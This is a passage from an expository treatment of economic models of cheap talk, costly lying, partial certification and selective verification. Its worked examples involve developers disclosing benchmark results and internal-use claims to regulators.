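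The sender may also do better with a vaguer ranking. In *Comparative cheap talk*, a professor recommends three students to an employer who hires anyone with an expected quality of at least 0.6. Without a ranking, each student has an expected quality of 0.5, and the employer hires none of them. A complete ranking gives estimates of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the employer hires only the best one. If the professor names the top two without saying which is better, the employer estimates 0.625 for each and hires both.

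### Unequal stakes and related scores

A sender usually cares more about some dimensions than others, which gives the receiver reason to doubt a plain ranking. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* shows that a sender whose payoff depends only on the receiver's estimates can always make some credible comparison, as long as the receiver knows how much the sender cares about each dimension.

Suppose a news network has information on two scandals and gains four times as much from a higher estimate of the first one's seriousness as from a higher estimate of the second's. If the network could just say which was worse, it would always name the first. If the scandals' seriousness scores, x₁ and x₂, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the network can credibly emphasise the second scandal when x₂ is above about 0.32 + 0.36x₁, and the first otherwise. When the network emphasises the first, the receiver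 mainly learns that the second is mild, so her estimate of the first rises only slightly.

| What the network emphasises | Estimate for the first scandal | Estimate for the second | Network's payoff (4a₁ + a₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| The first scandal | 0.56 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| The second scandal | 0.44 | 0.74 | 2.5 |

We can find this comparison by drawing a line through the middle of the square of possible scores and having the network report which side contains the true scores. Rotating the line 180 degrees swaps the two sides, so the difference in payoff between the two messages changes sign. Since this difference changes continuously with the angle, it must be zero at some angle, where the network gains nothing by misreporting.

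If the sender's payoff is linear in the receiver's estimates, the sender can reveal nearly everything in every direction except the weighted sum that the sender wants to raise. The receiver's estimate of that sum never changes.

The network also has no positive reason to tell the truth, since it gains equally from both messages. This matters if the sender cares even slightly about the true scores. In *Comparative cheap talk*, where the sender cares about them, a bias of 0.5 on each of two scores allows a credible comparison if the sender's weight on one is less than three times its weight on the other. With a bias of 1, the ratio must be less than 5/3. More dimensions help because some pair will have similar weights. With a bias of 1 and weights between 0.1 and 1, six independent scores always include a pair that the sender can credibly compare.

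Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, raise a broader objection: a message about one dimension often reveals something about another. Suppose a sender agrees with the receiver about the second score and loses (a₂ − x₂)², but also gains B for every point of her estimate of the first. If the scores are independent, it can report the second score exactly. Now suppose that each extra point on the second score raises the expected first score by half a point. If the receiver believed the report m, the sender's payoff would be −(m − x₂)² + Bm/2, plus a constant, and its best report would be

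m = x₂ + B/4.

The sender's interest in the first score now acts as a bias of B/4 on the second. If the second score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, Crawford and Sobel's limit applies, and unprovable claims about that score convey nothing once B reaches 1.

In an earlier working paper, *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Levy and Razin argue that when the conflict is large enough, informative equilibria depend on exact coincidences in the distribution and preferences. Their supplement to the 2007 paper proves a more limited bound for a general family of preferences. Under a condition on the distribution of the scores, the receiver chooses among a few actions in almost every case if the bias is large enough.

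Chakraborty and Harbaugh take limits in a different order from Levy and Razin. They fix the bias and show that a comparison remains credible if the dimensions are similar enough, whereas Levy and Razin fix the differences between the dimensions and let the bias grow. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* responds that as the bias grows, the sender's gain from departing from a credible comparison shrinks towards zero. Whether such comparisons remain credible in practice therefore depends on whether senders act on very small gains.

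### Two senders with different biases

A receiver can learn much more by consulting two senders whose biases point in different directions. Battaglini (2002) proved in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that full revelation is then generally possible, however large the conflict of interest is.

Suppose two advisers both know two scores. The first wants the receiver to overrate both scores by the same amount B, and the second wants her to overrate only the first score. The receiver asks the first adviser for the first score and the second adviser for the sum, then subtracts to get the second score.

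If the first adviser overstates the first score by t, the receiver's estimate of the second falls by t, because the second adviser's report fixes the sum. The first adviser's loss rises from 2B² to (t − B)² + (t + B)² = 2B² + 2t², so it does best by reporting honestly. If the second adviser misstates the sum, only the estimate of the second score changes, and the second adviser has no bias on that score. Each adviser can shift the receiver's estimates only in a direction in which it agrees with her, because she relies on the other adviser's report for the rest.

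The method fails if both biases lie along the same line. For example, if two employees both want the developer's scores overrated by equal amounts, the receiver has no second direction to use. In theory, a small difference in direction is enough for the method to work. Battaglini's 1999 draft of the paper shows that, with the squared losses used here, the advisers can't reach another equilibrium that both prefer, even if they agree on their reports beforehand.

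Levy and Razin's working paper points out that the result holds only if both advisers know exactly the same facts. In the example, the first adviser's report doesn't change what the receiver believes about the sum, because the second adviser has already told her the exact sum. If the second adviser knew the sum only roughly, the receiver would also use the first adviser's report to estimate it, which would give the first adviser a reason to exaggerate.

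Battaglini's draft also assumes that the scores can take any value. If they must lie between 0 and 1, a reported first score of 0.9 and a reported sum of 0.5 would imply a second score of −0.4, which is impossible. The receiver would know that at least one report was false but not which, and the equilibrium would depend on what she then believed. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) study restricted ranges like this.

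### Yes-or-no decisions

Talk from a single sender loses all influence if the receiver can only say yes or no, the sender always wants yes, and the sender knows the receiver's preferences. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, give a short proof:

1. Suppose one message leads to yes with a higher probability than another.
2. Every sender wants yes, whatever its scores, so none would send the message with the lower probability.
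3. All messages that senders actually use therefore lead to yes with the same probability, so the decision doesn't depend on what they say.

If the receiver would refuse without hearing from the sender, she also refuses after hearing from it, however many dimensions the evidence has. Suppose a regulator values a product at 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent scores distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and grants a licence if she expects a value of at least 1.6. Her initial estimate is 1.5, so she would refuse. If she believed the claim "the first score is higher", her estimate would rise to 1.67 and she would grant the licence. If she believed "the second is higher", it would fall to 1.33. Every developer would therefore claim that the first was higher, so she would learn nothing from the claim and would still refuse.

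The earlier examples avoid this result because the buyer with two products has three options, and the jurors and reviewers have private standards. A message can therefore change who says yes without giving the sender a reason to prefer one message to another. Talk can also regain influence if the receiver can check a dimension before deciding, or if some senders have to tell the truth.

### When lying has a cost

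A false claim may expose a developer to a lawsuit, or the developer's staff may refuse to make it. In the urn experiment described earlier, some students held back from misleading the receiver even though this cost them money. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies senders that can make any claim but face a larger penalty for a larger lie. These senders usually exaggerate, and a rational receiver discounts their claims accordingly.

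Suppose the sender's payoff is the receiver's estimate of the sender's score x, minus a penalty of 5(m − x)² for claiming m. If the receiver took claims at face value, the sender would exaggerate until a little more exaggeration raised the penalty as much as it raised the estimate. This happens when 10(m − x) = 1, so the sender would exaggerate by 0.1. A receiver who expects this subtracts 0.1 from each claim.

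Senders still exaggerate when receivers discount their claims. If a sender with a score of 0.5 honestly claimed 0.5, the receiver would discount the claim and estimate 0.4. The sender would avoid a lying cost of 0.05 but lower the receiver's estimate by 0.1. Senders therefore incur the lying cost even though their exaggerations deceive only readers who don't know to discount them.

This pattern changes at the ends of the scale. A sender with a score of 0 has no reason to inflate, because the receiver can't think any worse of it. Inflation is zero there and rises to about 0.08 at a score of 0.1. If 1 is the highest possible claim, it limits how much senders near the top can inflate. In the equilibrium for this example, all senders above about 0.84 claim 1, so the receiver can only estimate each one's score as their average, 0.92.

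When lying costs differ across dimensions, readers should discount the claims by different amounts. If the cost of lying on a second, independent dimension is 2.5(m − x)², senders in the middle of the scale inflate that score by about 0.2. A developer might face the higher cost for a score on a benchmark that outsiders can rerun and the lower cost for a claim about internal use. A reader who doesn't know these costs can't tell how much to discount either claim.

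In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) lets the sender combine cheap talk with claims on which lying is costly. As the cost of lying shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk.

Costly lies can also influence a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a regulator grants a licence only if she expects a score of at least 0.6. Scores are uniform between 0 and 1, so without any claims she expects 0.5 and refuses. A licence is worth 1 to the developer, and claiming a score of m when the true score is x costs it 4(m − x)², so no developer will exaggerate by more than 0.5. In one equilibrium, the regulator licenses anyone who claims at least 0.85. Developers with scores between 0.35 and 0.85 all claim exactly 0.85, and she is just willing to license them because their average score is 0.6. Those above 0.85 report their true scores and also get the licence.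 Those below 0.35 would have to exaggerate by more than 0.5 to get one, so they report truthfully and she refuses them.

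## Certifying one part and talking about the rest

A sender may be able to pay to have one dimension certified even if it can only make unverified claims about another. Bertomeu and Marinovic (2012), in *Certification vs. Credibility in the Presence of Soft Information*, study a sender with a hard part h, which a third party will certify for a fee c, and a soft part s, which nobody can certify. The true value is π = h + s, and the receiver pays the value she expects. For the developer in the opening example, h could be the benchmark result and s the model's behaviour during months of internal use.

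With probability γ, the sender must tell the truth, for example because its internal controls are strict. Otherwise, it can claim anything about what it hasn't certified. The receiver doesn't know which kind of sender she faces. Truthful senders still choose whether to buy a certificate, and those that don't must report their total value accurately. Bertomeu and Marinovic express credibility as odds, θ = γ/(1 − γ).

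The examples below use the same numbers unless otherwise noted. The hard part is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the soft part is −4 or 4 with equal probability, so both average zero. Two thirds of senders are truthful, so θ = 2, and a certificate costs 0.25. A sender's honesty, hard part and soft part are independent, so a third of all senders are truthful with a good soft part, a third are truthful with a bad one, and a third are untruthful.

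### Claims without a certificate

Suppose first that nobody certifies. A truthful sender with a bad soft part reports a total between −5 and −3. An untruthful sender would never claim so little, so the receiver believes the report and pays that amount.

Truthful senders with a good soft part report between 3 and 5, and untruthful senders imitate them. Every report that untruthful senders use must earn the same price, since they would otherwise all switch to the best-paid one. The two groups are equally large, and their true values average 4 and 0, so this price is 2. In general, the price equals the report up to a cap p̂, which solves

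p̂ = θ · E(π − p̂ | π > p̂) · Pr(π > p̂).

The left side is the receiver's loss on an untruthful sender, whose average value is zero. The right side is her gain on truthful senders worth more than the cap, multiplied by the odds of meeting a truthful sender. With a cap of 2, the right side is 2 × 2 × ½ = 2, as required.

To keep the price level, untruthful senders must choose high reports more often than low ones.

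| Report | Chance that the sender is untruthful | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 of 3 = 2 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 of 4 = 2 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 2/5 of 5 = 2 |

A truthful sender worth 5 therefore gets no more than one worth 3. Being vague doesn't help either, because the receiver learns as much from "at least 3" as from "5".

In ordinary cheap talk, words can mean whatever the two sides expect them to mean. Here truthful senders use words literally, so untruthful senders must do the same or reveal that they are untruthful. Bertomeu and Marinovic show that this holds even as the share of truthful senders approaches zero, although the cap then falls to zero too.

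### Adding a certificate for the hard part

Now suppose some senders certify h. An untruthful sender that does so can still lie about s, and it always claims 4. The receiver must work out what this claim is worth when it comes with a certificate. Truthful senders with a good soft part have weight γ/2, and untruthful senders, whose soft part averages zero, have weight 1 − γ. If both groups certify at the same rate for a given h, a claimed soft value of q is worth

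z = q · (γ/2) / (γ/2 + 1 − γ) = qθ/(2 + θ).

With q = 4 and θ = 2, this gives z = 2.

The main text of the 2012 paper instead gives z = qθ/(1 + θ), which would be 2.67. An earlier draft, *Disclosure of Hard vs. Soft Information* (Bertomeu and Marinovic, 2011), has the same formula. It would be correct if every truthful sender had a good soft part, but only half of them do. The appendix of the 2012 paper has qθ/(θ + 2), and its more general equation for the soft premium gives the same result.

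The remaining step is to find who buys the certificate. A sender that claims a good soft part gets h + z − c with a certificate. Without one, the receiver pays z plus the average hard part of those who don't certify. The sender at the threshold k is indifferent:

k + z − c = E(h | h ≤ k) + z, so k − c = E(h | h ≤ k).

The soft premium cancels, so the threshold is the same as in the model of costly proof with a single score. With these numbers, E(h | h ≤ k) is (k − 1)/2, so k = −0.5. Uncertified senders that make a high claim get −0.75 + 2 = 1.25. A certified sender with h = 0.6 gets 0.6 + 2 = 2.6, or 2.35 after the fee.

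Truthful senders with a bad soft part never certify. The receiver already believes their reports, so a certificate would cost 0.25 and change nothing.

| Sender | Share of all senders | Share that certify | Payoff after any fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, s = 4 | 1/3 | 3/4 | h + 1.75 if certified, 1.25 if not |
| Truthful, s = −4 | 1/3 | None | h − 4 |
| Untruthful | 1/3 | 3/4 | h + 1.75 if certified, 1.25 if not |

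This solution works only if the soft part matters enough that the price cap is above the value of every truthful sender with a bad soft part and below the value of every truthful sender with a good one. For these numbers, the paper's formula requires q to be at least 7/6, and q = 4 is well above that. The cap of 1.25 lies between −3 and 3, as it should.

### What the certificate says about the soft part

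Half of all senders certify, and half of those are untruthful. Among senders that don't certify, only one in six is untruthful. Bertomeu and Marinovic stress this result because it seems backwards. The senders with the most freedom to lie give up part of that freedom, by certifying, more often than the others do.

In an interview with Chipman (2016), Marinovic draws a practical lesson from the model: investors should be more wary of soft information from a firm that provides a lot of hard information. In the example, it would be a mistake to apply this lesson to a particular claim. Among senders that claim a good soft part, half are untruthful whether or not they certify. The uncertified group looks more honest overall only because it also contains all the truthful senders that admit to a bad soft part. Once a reader has seen the developer's claim about internal use, knowing that the developer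 hired an auditor for the benchmark doesn't help the reader judge whether that claim is honest.

The 2011 draft goes further and argues that a high soft claim is on average less credible without a certificate than with one. The example doesn't show this difference, since the receiver discounts high claims by an average of 2 with or without a certificate.

Although h and s are independent, the soft part averages 2 among certified senders and −2 among the rest. Certified senders are worth 2.25 on average and uncertified ones −2.25. But there are exceptions: an untruthful sender with h = 0.9 and s = −4 certifies even though it is worth −3.1, and a truthful sender with h = −0.6 and s = 4 is worth 3.4 but doesn't certify.

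The receiver can also learn more from an uncertified report than from a certified one. When a truthful sender reports −3.6 without a certificate, the receiver can infer both h = 0.4 and s = −4. Two thirds of uncertified senders are in this position. After a certificate and a claim that s = 4, she knows h exactly, but there is a one in four chance that s is −4. The variance of the sender's value is then 12, compared with 16.33 before any report and zero after the uncertified bad report.

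### When certification is free

If c is zero, the threshold falls to −1, so every sender that claims a good soft part certifies. A sender that made the same claim without a certificate would appear to have the lowest possible hard part and would get only 1.

Truthful senders with a bad soft part still have no reason to certify, because the receiver believes them anyway. Two thirds of senders therefore certify. The remaining third would lose nothing by certifying if the fee were zero, but any fee or inconvenience would stop them. This failure of unraveling is milder than the earlier ones, because the receiver learns everyone's hard part.

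In another equilibrium with free certification, nobody certifies and the cap is 2, as in the market without certificates. Suppose that when a sender certifies and claims that s = 4, the receiver assumes the soft part is average, but she still believes anyone who admits that s = −4. A sender with h = 1 would then get 1 by certifying and 2 by making an uncertified claim. The certificate would prove that h = 1 but lower the receiver's estimate of the soft part, which she cares about more.

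With this belief, the equilibrium requires θ to be at least 2/3, so at least 40% of senders must be truthful. If credibility were lower, the cap would fall below 1 and the senders with the best hard parts would certify. In the 2011 draft, the receiver responds more harshly, assuming that anyone who unexpectedly certifies has a bad soft part. Even a sender with h = 1 would then get −3 by certifying, so the equilibrium exists at every level of credibility.

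Inferring that the soft part is average is pessimistic, though it may seem neutral. If truthful and untruthful senders were equally likely to certify by accident, a certified claim that s = 4 would be worth 2. For nobody to certify, the receiver must value that claim at no more than 1, so she must treat the certificate itself as evidence of dishonesty.

Bertomeu and Marinovic object to these beliefs using a test Grossman and Perry proposed in 1986. Suppose all senders who claim a good soft part and have h above zero certify together. If the receiver recognises who they are, she values their soft claim at 2 and pays h + 2, which is more than the 2 they get without certificates. Senders with h below zero would lose by joining them, so the senders who gain are the ones she believes are certifying. The equilibrium therefore fails the test, which resembles the one Gieczewski and Titova use to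 rule out full silence.

The 2011 draft reaches the same conclusion by assuming that senders occasionally certify by mistake. The receiver then sees some certificates that have nothing to do with honesty and learns to value the soft claim at 2, so senders with good hard parts start to certify on purpose. Less demanding tests, including the widely used "intuitive criterion", do not rule out the equilibrium. The intuitive criterion excludes only beliefs that attribute the deviation to types that could not gain from it.

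The 2012 paper also proves that the equilibrium with certification is unique under certain conditions. One condition is that untruthful senders certify sometimes but not always, so the proof assumes that certification occurs. The refinement is therefore the only argument against the equilibrium without certification. In a market where nobody had hired an auditor before, readers might well ask why one developer suddenly did.

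Senders as a group gain nothing from certificates, as in the model of costly proof with a single score. With a fee of 0.25, half of them buy a certificate, so the average sender is 0.125 worse off.

### Fees, credibility and the spread of results

The table shows how the fee changes the equilibrium with certification.

| Fee | Share of senders that certify | Untruthful among the uncertified | Price of a high uncertified claim |
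|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 17% | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 25% | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 17% | 30% | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 2.00 |

A higher fee makes the uncertified group less honest, because the senders that stop certifying all claim a good soft part and half of them are untruthful. The price of an uncertified claim still rises, because these senders have better hard parts than those that were already uncertified, which makes a missing certificate weaker evidence of a poor hard part. Half of the remaining certified senders are untruthful at every fee below 1.

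With the fee at 0.25, credibility does not affect the threshold, because it raises the value of a soft claim by the same amount with or without a certificate.

| Truthful senders | θ | Value of a claim that s = 4 | Share that certify | Untruthful among the certified | Untruthful among the uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.33 | 56% | 67% | 29% |
| 67% | 2 | 2.00 | 50% | 50% | 17% |
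| 80% | 4 | 2.67 | 45% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 9 | 3.27 | 41% | 18% | 4% |

Senders certify less as credibility rises because more of those with bad soft parts are truthful and don't need a certificate. Heavy use of auditors is therefore a sign of low trust in this model. Bertomeu and Marinovic contrast this with empirical research that treats frequent disclosure as a sign of transparency.

The threshold stays fixed only if the soft part is important enough. If there is no soft part at all, the same assumptions give

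k = −1 + c(1 + √(1 + θ)).

The threshold for a fee of 0.25 is then −0.5 when nobody is truthful, −0.32 when θ = 2 and 0 when θ = 8. Credibility now directly replaces certification, because a receiver who trusts the sender's word about the hard part needs less proof.

A wider spread in the hard part increases certification, as it did with a single score. If h runs from −2 to 2, the threshold falls to −1.5 and the share of senders that certify rises from 50% to 58%. Among uncertified senders, the untruthful share falls from 17% to 10%. A wider spread in the soft part raises the price of good claims but does not change who certifies.

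Bertomeu and Marinovic also find that untruthful senders overstate more when credibility is high. In the example, raising θ from 2 to 9 increases the average overstatement in uncertified reports only from 4.01 to 4.03. The effect is small because the soft part has only two values and untruthful senders already claim the higher one.

It is larger when the soft part can take any value. Suppose the soft part is the only part and is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If two thirds of senders are truthful, the untruthful ones overstate by 0.76 on average. If eight in nine are truthful, the untruthful ones overstate by 0.83, but there are only a third as many of them, so the average overstatement across all senders falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

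Marinovic suggests in the interview that the scandals at Enron and WorldCom may have happened because American markets were trusted, and that regulators should worry more about frequent small frauds. The 2012 paper presents, as anecdotal evidence, a graph in which corrections to company accounts are larger on average when there are fewer of them. This pattern fits the model, but it would also appear if auditors missed most small misstatements, so a handful of large frauds is weak evidence that a market is otherwise honest.

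### A certifier that sets its own fee

If a single certifier sets the fee in advance, it gets fewer customers the more it charges. In the example, a fee of c earns it an average of c × ⅔(1 − c) per sender in the market, including those who don't certify. This is highest at a fee of 0.5, when a third of all senders certify and the certifier earns 1/6 per sender.

Doubling the spread of the hard part makes certificates more valuable, but the certifier responds by doubling its fee, so a third of senders still certify. Greater credibility doesn't change the fee, but it reduces the certifier's profit because fewer senders certify. In other models of certifiers, too, the fee can undo an expected increase in disclosure. In *Discretionary disclosures using a certifier* (Marinovic and Sridhar, 2015), for instance, disclosure can become less likely when it is more precise.

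The fee may be pure waste. Suppose each sender must spend 1 on a project before selling it, and the receiver can see this spending. With a fee of 0.25, an uncertified high claim sells for 1.25, so every untruthful sender goes ahead, even if its project is worth −4. Truthful senders go ahead only if their project is worth more than it costs. Averaged over all senders, the truthful ones create 1 in value, the untruthful ones destroy 0.33, and certificates use up another 0.125.

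The certificate does not stop any bad projects, because it gives no information about the soft part. It only moves money from senders with low hard parts to senders with high ones, so the spending on certificates is wasted. This waste peaks at the monopolist's fee of 0.5. A higher fee would reduce it, and a fee of 1 would eliminate it because nobody would certify.

This conclusion depends on the uncertified price covering the cost of the project. Certificates can be useful when an uncertified claim is not enough. Suppose a regulator grants a licence only if she expects a value of at least 2.5, and every developer values a licence at more than the fee of 0.25. If nobody could certify, she would value a high claim at 2 and refuse everyone. With certificates, she licenses developers that prove a hard part of at least 0.5 and claim a good soft part. They make up a sixth of all developers and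 are worth 2.75 on average. But a quarter of them have a bad soft part, which a certificate of the hard part cannot reveal.

### Requiring hard disclosure and reporting totals

Bertomeu and Marinovic reworked the paper as *A Theory of Hard and Soft Information* (2015), which *The Accounting Review* published in 2016. They again find that misreporting is more likely when a sender issues hard and soft information together, that unfavourable reports are more credible, and that relying on soft information alone tends to convey bad news. All three results hold in the example above.

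They also show that a soft report can look unbiased on average without being truthful. In one case from the 2012 paper, the report has only a soft part, half of senders are truthful, and the rest always claim the opposite of the truth. The average claim equals the average true value, but a claim of 4 is equally likely to come from a sender with 4 and a sender with −4. The receiver learns nothing, and since she pays zero after either claim, untruthful senders have no reason to change their behaviour. Comparing a developer's average claim with the average outcome would not reveal the false claims.

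Requiring senders to disclose hard information reduces the transmission of soft information. This result has the most direct bearing on regulation. One reason for it is that voluntarily admitting a weakness makes a sender's other claims more believable, and senders can't do this when disclosure is mandatory.

Suppose the hard part is 0 or 2 and the soft part is 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. Two thirds of senders are truthful. A certificate costs 1, and nobody is willing to pay for it. Untruthful senders claim a hard part of 2 and a soft part of 1, and the receiver pays 2 for this claim. They would get only 1 by saying "my hard part is 0 and my soft part is 1", so the receiver can trust a sender who says this.

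If a regulator makes everyone certify the hard part, senders can no longer choose whether to reveal a 0. Untruthful senders with a hard part of 0 now also claim a soft part of 1, and the receiver can no longer tell them from the truthful ones. So she values the soft claim at 0.75, whatever the hard part is.

| Average variance left after the reports | Voluntary certification | Mandatory certification |
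|---|---|---|
| Hard part | 0.44 | 0 |
| Soft part | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| Total value | 0.67 | 0.125 |

The mandate makes the receiver slightly less certain about the soft part but far better informed about the total. In the main example, if nobody certifies at first, the mandate raises the remaining variance of the soft part only from 7.94 to 8. Leaving aside the fee, a regulator who cares about the total would therefore accept the mandate in both cases. A regulator who cares mainly about the soft part, such as a developer's conduct during internal use, would have some reason to reject it.

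A mandate can also be narrower. In *Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure*, Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue find that an efficient policy requires firms to disclose bad news below a lower threshold and keeps disclosure of good news above an upper threshold voluntary. They also find that well-designed mandates can replace excessive voluntary disclosure.

The published paper also finds that aggregating hard and soft information makes all of it soft. Suppose an auditor verifies h, but the developer publishes only an overall safety score equal to h + s. If the developer can choose any value for s, it can produce any total regardless of h, so the total proves nothing about what the auditor found. If s has a known limit, the total can still prove something about h. For example, if s cannot exceed 4, a total of 4.5 proves that h is at least 0.5. In both cases, the reader would learn more from seeing h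 separately.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The cleanest results require total value to be the sum of the two parts. Bertomeu and Marinovic acknowledge that this excludes cases where the value of one part depends on the other. Their examples are an unpaid bill, worth the amount owed times the chance of payment, and a firm with an innovative leader that can do well even without existing assets.

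Suppose, for example, that h lies between 0 and 1 and s is 0 or 1. With θ = 2, a claim that s = 1 is true with probability 0.75. The table shows how much a sender who claims s = 1 gains by proving that the hard part is 0.4 higher than the receiver would otherwise assume.

| How the parts combine | Gain from proof when θ = 0 | θ = 2 | θ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, h + s | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Product, hs (supermodular) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
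| Better of the two, max(h, s) (submodular) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

If the value is the product of the parts, credibility makes proof more valuable, because a good benchmark score matters only if the rest of the system also works. If only the better part matters, a credible soft claim makes proof almost worthless. At a fee of 0.25, this sender would certify at any level of credibility θ in the additive case, only at a high enough θ in the product case, and never when only the better part matters. A regulator who requires several safeguards at once should therefore see more demand for certificates from trusted developers, whereas the additive model predicts less.

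The independence of the hard and soft parts matters at least as much. In the main example, suppose senders with better hard parts tend to have better soft parts, so that the chance of s = 4 rises evenly from 25% when h = −1 to 75% when h = 1. Certifying h and claiming s = 4 is then worth 0 at h = −1, 2 at h = 0 and 3.2 at h = 1. Proof of a strong hard part now also supports the soft claim, and the best senders gain more by certifying.

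If the relationship is reversed, proving a better result can lower the price. A certified sender with h = 1 gets 1 + 0 = 1 before the fee, while one with h = −1 gets −1 + 3.2 = 2.2. This could happen if a developer raised its benchmark score by neglecting things that the benchmark doesn't measure. *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft* finds that disclosure itself can cause this kind of substitution. When firms disclose more hard information, such as earnings, managers cut investment in intangible assets to raise the reported figure. The Bertomeu and Marinovic model can't show this effect because the sender's h and s are fixed before anyone reports.

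The receiver also needs a good estimate of how many senders are truthful. If she thinks two thirds are truthful when only one third are, she pays 2 for a certified soft claim worth 0.8. She can't correct the error by studying the certificates, because they concern only the hard part. She would need to learn how past soft claims turned out, but the model has only one period. Bertomeu and Marinovic note that over several periods a sender might certify or report bad news to build a reputation it could use later. A record of candour would then be weaker evidence of honesty than it is in the model.

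The model requires truthful senders to report what they find. Letting them withhold bad news would change little if the receiver knew they had measured it, because the receiver would treat silence as bad news and the usual unraveling would follow. But if a developer might never have examined its months of internal use, it could hide bad news by staying silent, without lying, as in the earlier models of possible ignorance. Truthful bad reports would then be rarer, and much of the model depends on them.

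## When the receiver chooses what to check

In the last section, the sender decided whether to have a dimension certified. A regulator may instead verify a developer's claims herself, and she can hear all of them before deciding which one to check. If the developer doesn't know which claim she will pick, one check can deter false claims on several dimensions.

### One check and a yes-or-no decision

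*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a receiver who can check only one dimension before accepting or rejecting the sender's request. The sender always wants her to accept. In one example, an employer has time to interview just one of a job applicant's two previous employers. The receiver sets a rule in advance that states what she will check after each possible claim and what she must find to accept. She looks for the rule with the fewest mistakes, counting both rejections of senders she should accept and acceptances of senders she should reject.

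Suppose a sender has two independent scores, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the receiver wants to accept if they add up to at least 1. If the receiver ignores what the sender says and always checks the first score, her best rule is to accept when it is at least 1/2, and she is wrong in one case in four. She does better if she lets the sender tell her which score to check and accepts if that score is at least 2/3. She then wrongly accepts one sender in nine and wrongly rejects one in eighteen, so she is wrong in only one case in six.

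Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better in this example. Suppose the receiver should accept a sender with scores of (0.6, 0.6) and reject senders with (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6). If she rejects the first sender's claim, she makes a mistake. If she checks the first score and accepts, the sender with (0.6, 0.3) could have made the same claim and passed. If she checks the second score and accepts, the sender with (0.3, 0.6) could have passed. Under any rule, the chances of a mistake on these three senders add up to at least 1. Enough such groups fit into the square of possible scores to make the overall chance of a mistake at least one sixth.

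### Why an unpredictable check can help

Randomness doesn't help the receiver in that example, but it can when there are three dimensions. Suppose a regulator wants to license a developer only if at least two of three safeguards are present, and each is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Under the best rule, the developer names two safeguards, and the regulator checks one of them at random and grants the licence if that safeguard is present.

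| Regulator's rule | Share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 50% |
| License anyone who can show the first or the second safeguard | 25% |
| Ask for two names and check one at random | 18.75% |

The second rule is the best of those that don't use randomness. It wrongly licenses a developer that has only the first safeguard or only the second. Under the third rule, every developer with at least two safeguards names two that it has and passes. A developer with only one must also name one it lacks, and the regulator catches it half the time.

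Random checks help even more when neither dimension is informative by itself. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a judge wants to release a suspect only if two witnesses contradict each other, but can investigate only one witness. If each witness is equally likely to have given any of ten accounts, releasing everyone is wrong 10% of the time, and the best rule without randomness is wrong 9% of the time. If the suspect's lawyer must say what each witness claimed and the judge investigates one at random, the error rate falls to 5%.

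*A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) lets the sender choose the evidence instead, and proves that the receiver then gains nothing by randomizing. If she accepts a piece of evidence only half the time, she would do at least as well by always accepting it or always rejecting it. In the example with three safeguards, a developer that chooses which one to demonstrate never has to reveal that another is missing, so the regulator can't get below 25%.

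The receiver can still choose which evidence to accept. Suppose a request is justified if at least three of five facts support it, each fact independently does so with probability 1/2, and the sender can show only two. If the receiver accepts any two supporting facts, she is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases, those where exactly two facts support the request. If she divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and demands two supporting facts from the same group, she is wrong in only 4. She still accepts every justified request, because any three supporting facts include two from the same group, but she rejects the request in six of the ten cases where only two facts support it.

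According to *Selected Facts*, a sender who picks the evidence does not always show its strongest fact in the equilibrium that is best for the sender, so the receiver must allow that the sender may be understating its case.

### Learning both scores from one check

A receiver who can pay the sender according to what she infers may learn much more than one who can only accept or reject. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, consider a firm that wants to know a programmer's mathematics score, x, and coding score, y, but can test only one. The programmer wants the firm's estimate of x + y to be as high as possible. If he chooses the test, the firm learns his better score and knows only that the other is lower. It can learn both scores exactly if he chooses the odds of each test instead:

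1. The sender names a number p. An honest sender names x/(x + y), the first score's share of the total.
2. The receiver checks the first score with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p.
3. If she sees x, she infers a total of x/p. If she sees y, she infers a total of y/(1 − p).

For a sender with x = 0.8 and y = 0.2, the honest answer is 0.8. The receiver then infers a total of 1 from either score, since 0.8/0.8 = 1 and 0.2/0.2 = 1. The table shows what happens if the sender names a different number.

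| p the sender names | Total inferred from the first score | Total inferred from the second score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.14 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | Never checked | 0.80 |

A sender that names 0.5 is claiming that its two scores are equal. This claim pays off if the receiver checks the high score and backfires if she checks the low one. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the two effects cancel exactly:

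p · x/p + (1 − p) · y/(1 − p) = x + y.

The sender therefore can't gain by misreporting, but it often doesn't lose either, like the news network that gained equally from emphasising either scandal. Some lies do lower its payoff. If the sender names 0.9 and the receiver sees a second score of 0.2, she infers a first score of 1.8. If scores can't exceed 1, she knows the sender lied. Even if she then assumes the first score is 1, the sender's average payoff is only 0.92.

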